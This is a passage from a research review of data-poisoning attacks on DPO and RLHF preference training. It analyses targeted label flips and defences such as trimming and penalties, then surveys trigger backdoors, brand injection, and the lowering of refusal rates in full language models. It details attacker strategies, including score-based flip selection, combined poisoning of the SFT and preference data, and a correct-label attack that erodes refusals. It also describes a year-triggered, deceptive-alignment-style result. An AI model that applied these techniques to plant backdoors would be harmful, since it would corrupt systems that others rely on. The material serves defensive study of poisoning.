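For the targeted attack, Yang and colleagues chose the target θ† = 2θ_ref − θ*, the reflection of the clean DPO solution θ* through the reference θ_ref. With 48,000 flips, the greedy search cancelled all but 9.4% of the clean gradient at that target. This tests the search more realistically than the planted attacks do, because comparisons far outnumber features and a good set of flips was not guaranteed to exist.

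Even so, the attack fell well short of its target, which is 40.3 from θ*. DPO trained on the flipped labels ended 30.7 from θ*, so it was at least 9.6 from the target. A fairly small gradient error can leave a large parameter error when the loss has little curvature.

Trimming without a penalty did worse than DPO. Trim-K ended 32.3 from the clean parameters, and its KL divergence was also higher than DPO's. Only 20,232 of the 48,000 flipped comparisons were among those with the highest scores, so trimming removed more correct labels than wrong ones. Among comparisons with nonzero scores, trimming lowered the share of flipped labels only from 38% to 36%, and it removed many of the most informative correct labels.

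Adding the penalty helped much more, reducing DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296. Trimming then lowered it to 0.1176, so the penalty accounts for about 93% of the total improvement. When Yang and colleagues instead removed the same number of comparisons at random, the divergence averaged about 0.127. This suggests that most of trimming's small contribution came from the ranking by score.

That contribution has another possible explanation. Removing the longest feature differences weakens the data's influence on the parameters, so the same λ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Random trimming doesn't have this effect. Training without trimming but with a larger λ would help separate the two explanations.

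With the penalty, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K ended 21.2 and 21.5 from θ*. Since θ† is the reflection of θ* through the reference, the reference lies halfway between them, about 20.2 from θ*. By this measure, skipping DPO altogether would have left a developer slightly closer to the clean policy than using either defence.

The reference had an advantage in this experiment too. Yang and colleagues fitted it to the same 160,000 comparisons, and must have done so before the attack because the attack's target depends on the reference. The penalty therefore pulled the policy towards parameters learned from clean labels, which a real developer may not have.

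The distance of 20.2 is also too large for the stability theorem to be useful. The theorem's region must contain the clean solution, so its radius R must be at least 20.2. For a feature difference of length 1, the curvature factor can then fall to about two billionths. The experiment can test whether the defences work on this dataset, but not whether the theorem's bound is good.

### How the rival defences compare

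WDPO and KLDPO have lower divergences than any version of trimming under the targeted attack. But their results range only from 0.089 to 0.107 with or without flipped labels, as one would expect of policies that stay near the reference. At the start of training, the extra term in WDPO equals a quadratic penalty with λ = 0.01, ten times the strength used in the other methods. The published comparison has no row for the reference policy, which would show how much these two methods had learned.

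The targeted attack harmed rDPO and Dr. DPO most, with divergences more than three times that of undefended DPO. This fits the theory, because neither method's assumptions hold when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. A developer who uses a defence designed for random errors could therefore be worse off under a targeted attack than one who uses no defence.

### Smaller attacks and other datasets

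Yang and colleagues describe flipping 30% of the labels as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice. An attacker would need to control nearly a third of the labels and know every comparison and the encoder. To study smaller attacks, they ran targeted attacks on 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in three datasets, with 6,000 training comparisons from each.

The additional datasets were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) and UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI model's scores. The divergences below are averages over three runs and use only the two responses in each held-out comparison, so they are not on the same scale as the earlier ones.

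| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
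| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At a 5% budget, the penalty at least doubled the divergence because its bias outweighed the damage it prevented. At 20% and 30%, it clearly reduced the divergence on all three datasets. These runs used θ_ref = 0, which contains no information from clean labels, so the penalty can help without the advantage it had in the larger experiment. Trimming alone did not improve on DPO for any dataset or budget, and adding trimming to the penalty lowered the divergence by at most 0.004.

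The results for flipping 5% of the labels may understate what a small attack can do. Yang and colleagues used the same distant target for every budget, and flipping 5% of the labels could cancel only about a third of the gradient at that target. An attacker with so few flips would do better to choose a nearer target.

### Choosing K

To test the effect of wrong guesses of K, Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack on 20% of the labels and varied the defender's assumed share from 0% to 32%. On Stanford Human Preferences, the divergence for trimming without a penalty rose from 0.074 when the defender assumed no flips to 0.089 when it assumed 32%. With the penalty, the divergence fell slightly, from 0.039 to 0.036.

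In the simulations, the defender could also choose K by measuring each policy's divergence from the one trained on clean labels, using 500 held-out comparisons. Without a penalty, the best choice for Trim-K was no trimming in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, it was 32%, the largest value available, in eight of nine. Neither is close to the true figure of 20%, so the K that works best doesn't show how many labels are wrong. A real defender couldn't choose K this way, because they wouldn't have a policy trained on clean labels.

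## What changes when the policy is a neural network

The simulations used a frozen text encoder, so training could change only the weights on its features. When a developer trains a whole language model with DPO, the features change too. Most of the derivation still applies because it doesn't depend on the features. The formula for the optimal policy, the cancellation of Z(x) and the implicit reward β·log(π/π_ref) hold for any policy that gives every response positive probability. A flipped label still trains the model towards an implicit reward gap with the wrong sign. But the gradient shift it causes is no longer constant, so the guarantees for attackers and defenders that rely on a constant shift no longer hold.

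### The general flip identity

Flipping a label changes the loss for that comparison from ℓ(z) to ℓ(−z), which equals ℓ(z) + z for any policy. The gradient therefore changes by the gradient of z:

∇ℓ_flipped(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ) = β( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ),

where y_w is the preferred response before the flip. Yang and colleagues prove this in an appendix to their attack paper. For a log-linear policy, the difference in brackets is the fixed vector v, but for a neural network it generally changes during training. Flipping a label also changes the curvature of the loss, because z is no longer linear in θ. Neural reward models lose the constant shift for the same reason.

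When the policy is a neural network, the effect of flipping a label on the gradient can depend on the current weights, as a network with two weights shows. Suppose again that 80 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, but let the log-odds of A be the product a·w of two trainable weights. Flipping a label that favours A shifts the gradient with respect to (a, w) by (w, a). This shift is (1, 1) when a = w = 1 and (0.5, 2) when a = 2 and w = 0.5, although both settings give A a probability of 73%.

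### What the attacker and the defender lose

An attacker can still build a flip dictionary at the target parameter θ†. If the flips cancel the clean gradient there, the attacked loss has zero gradient at θ†, so θ† is a stationary point. Yang and colleagues name three difficulties with going further.

First, the attack needs more computation and storage. The attacker has to run backpropagation separately for every comparison, and for a model with 7 billion parameters, each column of the dictionary has 7 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, 160,000 columns would take up about 2.2 petabytes, compared with about 250 megabytes if each column held 384 fixed features at four bytes each.

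The other two difficulties are that the condition describes the loss only at θ†, and a small gradient there no longer guarantees that training ends nearby. In the two-weight network, the clean gradient is (100σ(aw) − 80)·(w, a). An attacker who wants the policy to be indifferent can aim for any setting with aw = 0. At a = 1 and w = 0, cancelling the gradient takes 30 flips, as it did for the log-linear policy. At a = w = 0, the gradient is already zero, so the condition holds with no flips. But that point is a saddle, from which the loss falls in some directions, and training from almost any other starting point ends with A at 80%.

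When a large model has far more parameters than comparisons, the gradients of the comparisons are probably linearly independent. The loss then has no finite solution without a penalty, as in the log-linear case, so an attacker would have to predict the whole training run, including when the developer stops it.

The defender can still score comparisons without knowing which labels are wrong, because at any fixed θ, flipping a label does not change the length of the shift. But the ranking may change during training, so scores computed at the start can go out of date.

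### Tests on a small neural policy

In an appendix to their October 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues tested their defences on a small nonlinear policy. They reduced frozen MiniLM features to 32 numbers and fed them into a network with one hidden layer of eight units and 272 trainable weights. They trained the network on 6,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with three random seeds.

The target was the same network trained with every label reversed. The greedy search used the exact flip vectors at that target. With 30% of the labels flipped, it cancelled all but 9.7% of the clean gradient, about as much as in the log-linear simulations.

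The table gives the average KL divergence of the clean-data policy from each trained policy, measured over 100 candidate responses to each of 500 prompts. The defences either scored the comparisons once, before training, or rescored them every 500 steps during the 10,000-step training run.

| Method | Scores from the start | Recomputed scores |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.213 | |
| DPO with penalty | 0.141 | |
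| Trim-K | 0.297 | 0.294 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.115 | 0.106 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.128 | 0.122 |

The methods ranked in the same order as in the large log-linear simulation. Trimming alone made the result worse, and the penalty provided most of the improvement. Combined with the penalty, trimming contributed more than it did in the simulation, accounting for about a quarter of the total reduction. With 5% of the labels flipped, every method with a penalty did worse than plain DPO.

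Recomputing the scores helped all four trimming methods a little, so the initial ranking had lost only a little of its value by the end of training. The 1,800 highest-scoring comparisons included 40.9% of the flipped ones at the start, and between 41.5% and 45.8% at the last update.

These results show that the defences can tolerate some nonlinearity, but they are little evidence of how the defences would perform on language models. The encoder was frozen, so the network never learned new text features. The network had about 22 comparisons for every trainable weight, whereas a language model has many more weights than comparisons. The reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so the penalty pulled the trained policy towards a network with no useful knowledge.

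### When a linear approximation is reasonable

If training moves the parameters only slightly, the log-linear theory may still be approximately right. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the implicit reward gap as

z(θ) ≈ z(θ₀) + Φ·(θ − θ₀), where Φ = β( ∇log π_θ₀(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ₀(y_l|x) )

and θ₀ holds the starting parameters. DPO then becomes logistic regression again, with Φ in place of βv, and flipping a label shifts the gradient by the constant Φ. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses a similar expansion and bounds its error.

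The theoretical support comes from neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, which describes networks whose gradients hardly change during training. The kernel is the table of dot products between the gradients of different examples, and it determines how a linearised model learns. *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes that researchers developed this theory mainly for fully connected networks and have only partly extended it to transformers, the architecture of most language models.

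The approximation is easy to defend for a single training step. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates that with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a gradient of length about 1, the first-order effect is around 10⁻⁵ and the second-order effect around 10⁻¹⁰. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, these become 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, so the first-order effect is only 100 times the second-order effect, down from 100,000 times. The comparison also leaves out the size of the network's second derivatives.

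A small β probably makes long runs harder to approximate, because the policy can move a long way before the gradient weights become small.

Some research on fine-tuning more generally supports linearisation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, and argues that suitable regularisation can keep the two close. It also describes earlier work that bounded the difference between the kernels of full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains fewer parameters by adding the product of two thin trainable matrices to each frozen weight matrix. But that work found that fine-tuning does not always behave linearly.

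Using LoRA does not by itself make the flip vector constant, because LoRA multiplies two matrices together, just as the two-weight network multiplies a and w. Developers usually start one matrix at zero, so the flip vector's entries for the other matrix are zero at first and become nonzero as training proceeds.

The evidence from preference training also depends on how far training moves the model's parameters. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) uses the NTK approximation to explain why lightly fine-tuned image models worked well with its method, but notes that long training at a high learning rate can make the approximation fail. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model that is linear in the parameter update by construction, so its results are not evidence that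 ordinary DPO stays linear.

An attacker or defender could check a particular model by computing some flip vectors before and after a trial run. If their lengths and directions barely change, the log-linear calculations are a reasonable guide. It would be unwise to assume this for a long run with a small β.

### Preferred responses that become less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied why preferred responses can become less likely while the DPO loss falls, an effect they call likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones, including responses with the opposite meaning.

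Suppose a model can answer "Never", "No" or "Yes", and a single feature measures how strongly each answer denies something, with values 2, 1 and −1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowers the weight θ on this feature, and lowering θ favours "Yes" most.

| Change in θ | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.693 |
| −1 | 68% | 3% | 29% | 0.644 |
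| −2 | 24% | 0.4% | 76% | 0.598 |

Razin and colleagues observed this in language models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 on average, and variants of "Yes" gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39. These experiments had no long responses or conflicts between training examples, which researchers had earlier proposed as causes. IPO produced similar results.

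A language model computes next-token probabilities by turning the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation, and comparing it with an output vector for each possible token. Training on a preferred and a rejected token moves the hidden representation along the difference between their output vectors. If the two tokens have similar meanings, most of what their vectors share cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token and may match an unrelated or opposite one.

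Longer responses add a hidden representation for every token. When the representations of the two responses overlap, lowering the probability of the rejected response also tends to lower that of the preferred one. Razin and colleagues measure the overlap with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden representations over the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation treats hidden representations as freely trainable, so they tested the score on real models.

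One study ranked comparisons from two public datasets by CHES score and trained on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the preferred responses always fell further in groups with higher scores. Edit distance and the similarity of the final hidden representations did not predict the falls. Since the CHES score is computed from the model before training, its success is also indirect evidence that the starting representations can predict the effects of a short training run.

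In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. They had each model write two responses to each prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. On more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO then lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

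Training only on the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals, and raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the data worked similarly well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

### What displacement could mean for corrupted labels

Razin and colleagues did not study attacks, so these conclusions about corrupted labels are inferences. The clearest is that a drop in refusals after DPO does not prove that the labels were poisoned. An experiment on label flips needs to compare its model with one trained on the clean labels, because clean training may cause much of the damage.

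An attacker who can add comparisons might also exploit displacement using only correct labels. They could add pairs of similar refusals to unsafe prompts and mark the slightly better one in each pair as preferred. Training on these pairs could make the model more likely to comply with such prompts, but a reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong.

Flipped labels could cause displacement by making the same response preferred for some prompts and rejected for others. Razin and colleagues show that a preferred response loses more probability when it is also the rejected response for other prompts. Stock refusals appear on many prompts, so a flip that marks one as rejected could lower its probability on prompts whose labels are correct.

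The CHES filter would not necessarily remove flipped labels. Flipping a label changes the term that the score subtracts from ‖H_w‖² to ‖H_l‖², so an attacker can influence which comparisons the filter keeps. Flipping labels cannot do this with the score Trim-K uses for log-linear policies. The average of a pair's CHES scores under the two possible labels is −½‖H_w − H_l‖², so pairs with very different responses tend to score low under either label. A comparison between a refusal and a harmful answer may therefore pass the filter even if its label has been flipped.

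Filtering can also concentrate an attack. If a developer keeps 500 of 10,000 comparisons, an attacker who predicts which ones will be kept can corrupt 10% of the training data by flipping 50 labels. Trim-K removes the pairs whose responses differ most, which are broadly the kind that the CHES filter keeps, so a developer who used both would risk discarding most of the useful comparisons.

### How the implicit reward generalises

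With neural networks, DPO and reward-model RLHF can learn different rewards from the same comparisons, even when both start from the same language model. An explicit reward model usually computes its score from the hidden representation of the whole response, while DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities of individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues found early evidence that DPO policies generalise to unfamiliar data about as well as PPO policies, but left the question open.

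Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured how often the implicit and explicit rewards ranked two responses correctly, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on data like the training set, and in more than 90% on other datasets. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

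*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap between implicit and explicit rewards to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. If the hidden representations are fixed, a training step raises the explicit reward of any response whose representation is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. The change in the implicit reward also depends on whether the tokens match, so the implicit reward of a response with a similar meaning but different tokens can fall when the preferred response's reward rises.

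In the extreme case of one-token responses, DPO provably fails to learn how to rank tokens outside the training data. Each token has its own output vector, and DPO changes only the vectors of tokens that appear in the comparisons. The log-odds between two unseen tokens therefore stay the same as under the reference policy, so the implicit reward gap is zero and the accuracy is 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if its hidden representations capture the relevant meaning. The simulations did not reveal this weakness because their encoder gave the policy features of the whole text.

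In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, using four handwritten examples of each kind. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, meaning it almost always preferred disagreement.

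Larger tests with six models gave smaller and more mixed differences. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
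| RewardMATH | Another mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward does worse than an explicit reward model when the wording changes but the task does not. When models trained on chat data judge mathematics and code, the implicit reward does better by almost 10 percentage points, which the token-level explanation doesn't account for. The two studies also disagree about familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found almost no gap between the two kinds of reward.

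Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new graphs, although the model generated no correct cycles. Difficulty with generation therefore doesn't explain the gap in ranking accuracy.

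None of these experiments used corrupted labels, and the token-level explanation suggests effects in both directions. If an explicit reward model generalises by meaning, the effect of a flipped label can spread to differently worded responses, but so can the effects of correct labels on similar comparisons, which may outweigh it if they are in the majority. With DPO, a flipped label may have less effect on new wording, or even the opposite effect if the reversal in the paraphrase test also occurs with wrong labels. This would barely hinder an attacker who wants the model to produce a particular phrase, but one who wants to change its behaviour across many phrasings might need to flip labels on more varied examples.

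Ranking accuracy also doesn't determine how the final policy behaves. In reward-model RLHF, the second stage trains a language model token by token and corrects only the responses that the policy samples. The implicit reward affects later labels directly when a developer uses it to judge new responses for another round of DPO. Lin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B and measured its win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following benchmark. After two further rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. If the original comparisons contained flipped labels, either kind of reward could pass the errors on to the new comparisons.

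## Poisoning experiments on full language models

Experiments on full language models can test whether wrong labels make a model write harmful or promotional text, which simulations with fixed text features cannot do. Training is expensive, so most studies try only a few settings, usually on models with up to 13 billion parameters. The studies also measure success in different ways.

Most of the attacks use a trigger. In the log-linear theory, a trigger can add features that no clean comparison contains, so clean labels don't counteract the attack in those directions. An attacker with a trigger should therefore need far fewer comparisons than one who wants to change how the model answers ordinary prompts.

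### Random and selected flips in DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data, which contains 42,537 comparisons. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on the poisoned data with LoRA, using β = 0.1 in most runs. They tested the trigger attacks on 200 prompts and measured harm in two ways. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. A reward model trained on clean data also scored the responses with and without the trigger, and the difference in score measures how much worse the trigger makes the responses.

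The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B after five epochs, or passes through the data. "Selected" means that the flipped comparisons were those with the largest implicit reward gaps under a policy trained on clean labels.

| Labels flipped | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
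| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

By GPT-4's rating, 0.5% of selected flips, or about 212 comparisons, did as much damage as 4% of random ones. The selected flips looked less effective when measured by reward gap, reaching only 58% of the effect of random flips at 5%. The 0.5% result also depends on long training, since after two epochs the GPT-4 rating was 2.09 for selected flips and 1.99 for random ones. On Mistral, 0.5% of selected flips produced a reward gap of 1.62 after five epochs, while 1% produced 4.57. A lower β made the attack more effective.

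Selecting comparisons by gradient direction worked better than selecting them at random but worse than selecting them by score. Pathmanathan and colleagues also used gradient direction to narrow the 5% of the Mistral comparisons selected by score to 1%. This gave a reward gap of 2.82, compared with 4.57 for the 1% with the highest scores. Spreading the flips across different kinds of prompt did not consistently help.

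Without a trigger, the attack needed far more flips. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Flipping half the labels at random leaves them favouring neither response on average, so the selected flips seem to have roughly cancelled the harmlessness training. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider an attack of that size impractical.

### Why selection by score works

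Pathmanathan and colleagues use the DPO gradient to explain the score as a low-compute way to find the comparisons that most influence training. But for a log-linear policy, flipping a comparison's label shifts the gradient by βv whatever its score, so the comparison's weight in the gradient doesn't explain the advantage.

The score is useful because it also depends on the direction of v. Suppose that clean training moves the parameters of a log-linear policy from θ_ref to θ*. The score of comparison i is then

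uᵢ = βvᵢ·(θ* − θ_ref).

Because training moves against the gradient, flipping the label pushes the parameters back towards θ_ref with strength uᵢ/‖θ* − θ_ref‖. Flipping the K labels with the highest scores gives the strongest total push of any K flips against what the model learned from the clean labels. This reasoning applies to a language model only as far as the linear approximation holds.

An attacker with a trigger wants to reverse the model's preferences on triggered prompts and leave the others alone. The score probably helps this attacker by finding clear examples. Rando and Tramèr trained a clean reward model on the same dataset, and it agreed with 73% of the held-out labels. About a quarter of random flips may therefore favour the response that such a model rates as less harmful, which works against the attacker. If 27 flips in every 100 cancel another 27, only 46 remain, so each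 selected flip would have about the same effect as two random ones. By GPT-4's rating, selection reduced the number of flips needed about eightfold, so the size of the difference between the responses probably matters too.

Selection did not help at 0.1%, which was only about 43 flips. The highest-scoring comparisons also differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

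### Differences between models

The choice of model can matter as much as the share of poisoned data. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, ran the same two DPO attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both attacks use a trigger:

- In content injection, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the preferred response in 3% of the comparisons so that it mentions a chosen brand or political topic. The measure is the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model mentions it when the trigger is present.
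- In alignment deterioration, the attacker swaps the responses in 5% of the comparisons to make the model worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The measure is the fall in the score that a separate reward model gives for that quality.

Fu and colleagues used Anthropic's data for content injection and UltraFeedback for deterioration. The table compares the smallest and largest models they tested in each of six families, with results averaged over four targets for each attack.

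| Family | Sizes | Content injection, small to large | Deterioration, small to large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 32B | 8.0 to 54.0 | 16.3 to 33.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4B, 14B | 36.8 to 81.9 | 24.5 to 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 9.7 to 15.0 | 13.1 to 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 10.6 to 8.9 | 20.1 to 24.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B, 9B | 2.3 to 0.7 | 24.1 to 26.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B | 66.9 to 12.0 | 20.2 to 24.0 |

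Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models are not inherently more resistant to poisoning. Results were mixed for content injection, but deterioration was worse for the larger model in all six families, perhaps partly because better models start with higher scores and so have further to fall. Under the deterioration attack, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

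The ranking of models depends heavily on the trigger. On Llama 3 8B, the success of one content-injection attack ranged from 5 to 97 points when only the trigger changed. On Qwen 1.5 14B, it ranged from 2 to more than 99. Since the main comparison used a single trigger, a model may have scored low only because that phrase worked poorly on it.

Without the trigger, most poisoned models stayed within 2 points of their clean versions, so a developer who tested them on ordinary prompts would have noticed little. But Llama 2 13B's rate of mentioning Starbucks changed by 16 points even without the trigger.

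Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with the share. The fitted lines suggest that small shares have little effect, although they conclude from the trend that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially. For Llama 3 8B with Tesla as the target, the line gives a mention rate of 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The line for another target gives a rate of 189% at 3%, so the relationship cannot hold across the whole range.

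In another test, the prompts stated a year, and only comparisons with later years were poisoned. The models also became less helpful for still later years that were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently after deployment. The result shows that a trigger can generalise along an ordered scale, but it is weak evidence about deception because the attacker's labels directly taught the models to treat later years differently.

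### Where poison weakens on the reward-model route

Rando and Tramèr found it easy to corrupt the reward model. With no poison, their 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the less harmful response in 73% of test comparisons containing the trigger. Randomly flipping labels in 0.5% of the data lowered this to 43%, and flipping 5% lowered it to 28%. A complete reversal of its preferences would give about 27%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed around 74%.

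Corrupting the final policy was harder. Rando and Tramèr trained Llama 2 policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters by PPO and tested them on 224 prompts. The trigger produced harmful responses on unfamiliar prompts and topics only when they poisoned at least 5% of the data. At 3%, the attack worked if they ran PPO for two epochs or poisoned only prompts about one topic, though the single-topic attack generalised poorly to other topics.

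Part of the gap between 0.5% and 5% comes from differences in how success was measured. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model was only about two thirds of the way to a full reversal, and its preference for harmful responses became more confident as the share of poisoned data grew.

PPO also reinforces only responses that the policy produces. If the starting model gives a harmful response to one triggered prompt in 10,000, sampling one response to each of the roughly 2,100 triggered prompts in a 5% share of the harmlessness data would have only about a one-in-five chance of producing even one harmful response. A poisoned reward model would then have almost no harmful responses to reward. In DPO, the harmful responses are already in the dataset, and every flipped comparison pushes the policy towards one.

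The attack that made models favour longer responses also had limited effect. *RLHFPoison* (2023) attributes this to the attacker being able to corrupt the reward model but not act directly on the reinforcement-learning stage. It also reports that a reward model with higher accuracy on safety did not reliably produce a safer policy, so reward-model accuracy alone is a poor measure of an attack's effect.

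The effect of poisoning can also grow during the second stage. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected comparisons favouring a chosen entity, equal to 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. They used Best-of-N training instead of PPO. For each prompt, an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model generated 32 responses, the reward model chose the best, and they trained the language model on the chosen responses. They repeated this three times.

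An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of responses. Attacks succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of entity, sentiment and dataset. In 10 of the 12 cases where the aim was praise, the final model praised the entity in at least 95% of its responses. Criticism was harder to induce, and in five cases the final rate was 3% or less.

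These attacks worked without a trigger and with a much smaller share of poisoned data than the 25% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed, but the aims were very different. An attacker who wants to reverse a model's general preference for harmless responses has to overcome most of the clean dataset, whereas few clean comparisons affect whether the model praises a particular company.

Baumgärtner and colleagues had also put the planted responses into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the policy already produced some of them. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model mentioned the entity in the intended tone in more than 5.3% of its samples. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned model's responses, it picked few of the planted mentions unless most of the responses already contained them. They therefore recommend taking the supervised fine-tuning data and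 the reward model's training data from different sources.

### DPO and PPO on the same data

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to poison only 0.5% of the data for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. But they did not run PPO themselves. They took its figure from Rando and Tramèr's work, and it is for random label flips, while the 0.5% figure is for selected ones. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels at random, they also had to poison 4% to 5% of the data for DPO, and they acknowledge that this gives no sign that DPO is more vulnerable.

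Choosing which comparisons to flip may still help an attacker more against DPO. Rando and Tramèr flipped the comparisons with the largest reward gaps under a clean reward model, and the overall effect on their poisoned reward model was close to that of random flips. With 3% of the data poisoned, selection lowered the poisoned model's accuracy on triggered prompts to 29%, compared with 38% for random flips, but at 0.5% selection was less effective than random flips. They ranked comparisons with a separate reward model, but Pathmanathan and colleagues used the implicit reward of the policy they were attacking. A fair test would apply equally well-informed selection to both methods.

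The closest comparison of DPO and PPO so far uses random label flips. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with each method on Anthropic's harmlessness data, adding the same kind of trigger and flips for both. They read the responses to measure how often the final model complied with held-out harmful requests containing the trigger.

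| Poisoned refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning | Poisoned preference comparisons | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

These figures are for Qwen3 1.7B. With PPO, poisoning even 5% of the preference data alone had almost no effect. PPO attacks succeeded on the larger models when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the supervised data. This suggests that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO to random triggered flips when the starting model is clean.

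The comparison is flawed because the paper also labels the PPO results as coming from Qwen3 1.7B, while its text describes that model as entirely resistant to poisoned PPO. If the label is right, the difference may partly reflect a small model's limited ability to learn the attack through PPO. If it is wrong, the DPO and PPO results come from different models.

These results still help explain the earlier findings. Rando and Tramèr included their poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, so their 5% figure describes an attack on both stages. They say the attack also works when the supervised data is clean, but Sanderson and colleagues did not find this with the same share of poisoned data. The poisoned supervised examples would give PPO harmful responses to reinforce, which would address the difficulty in the sampling example above.

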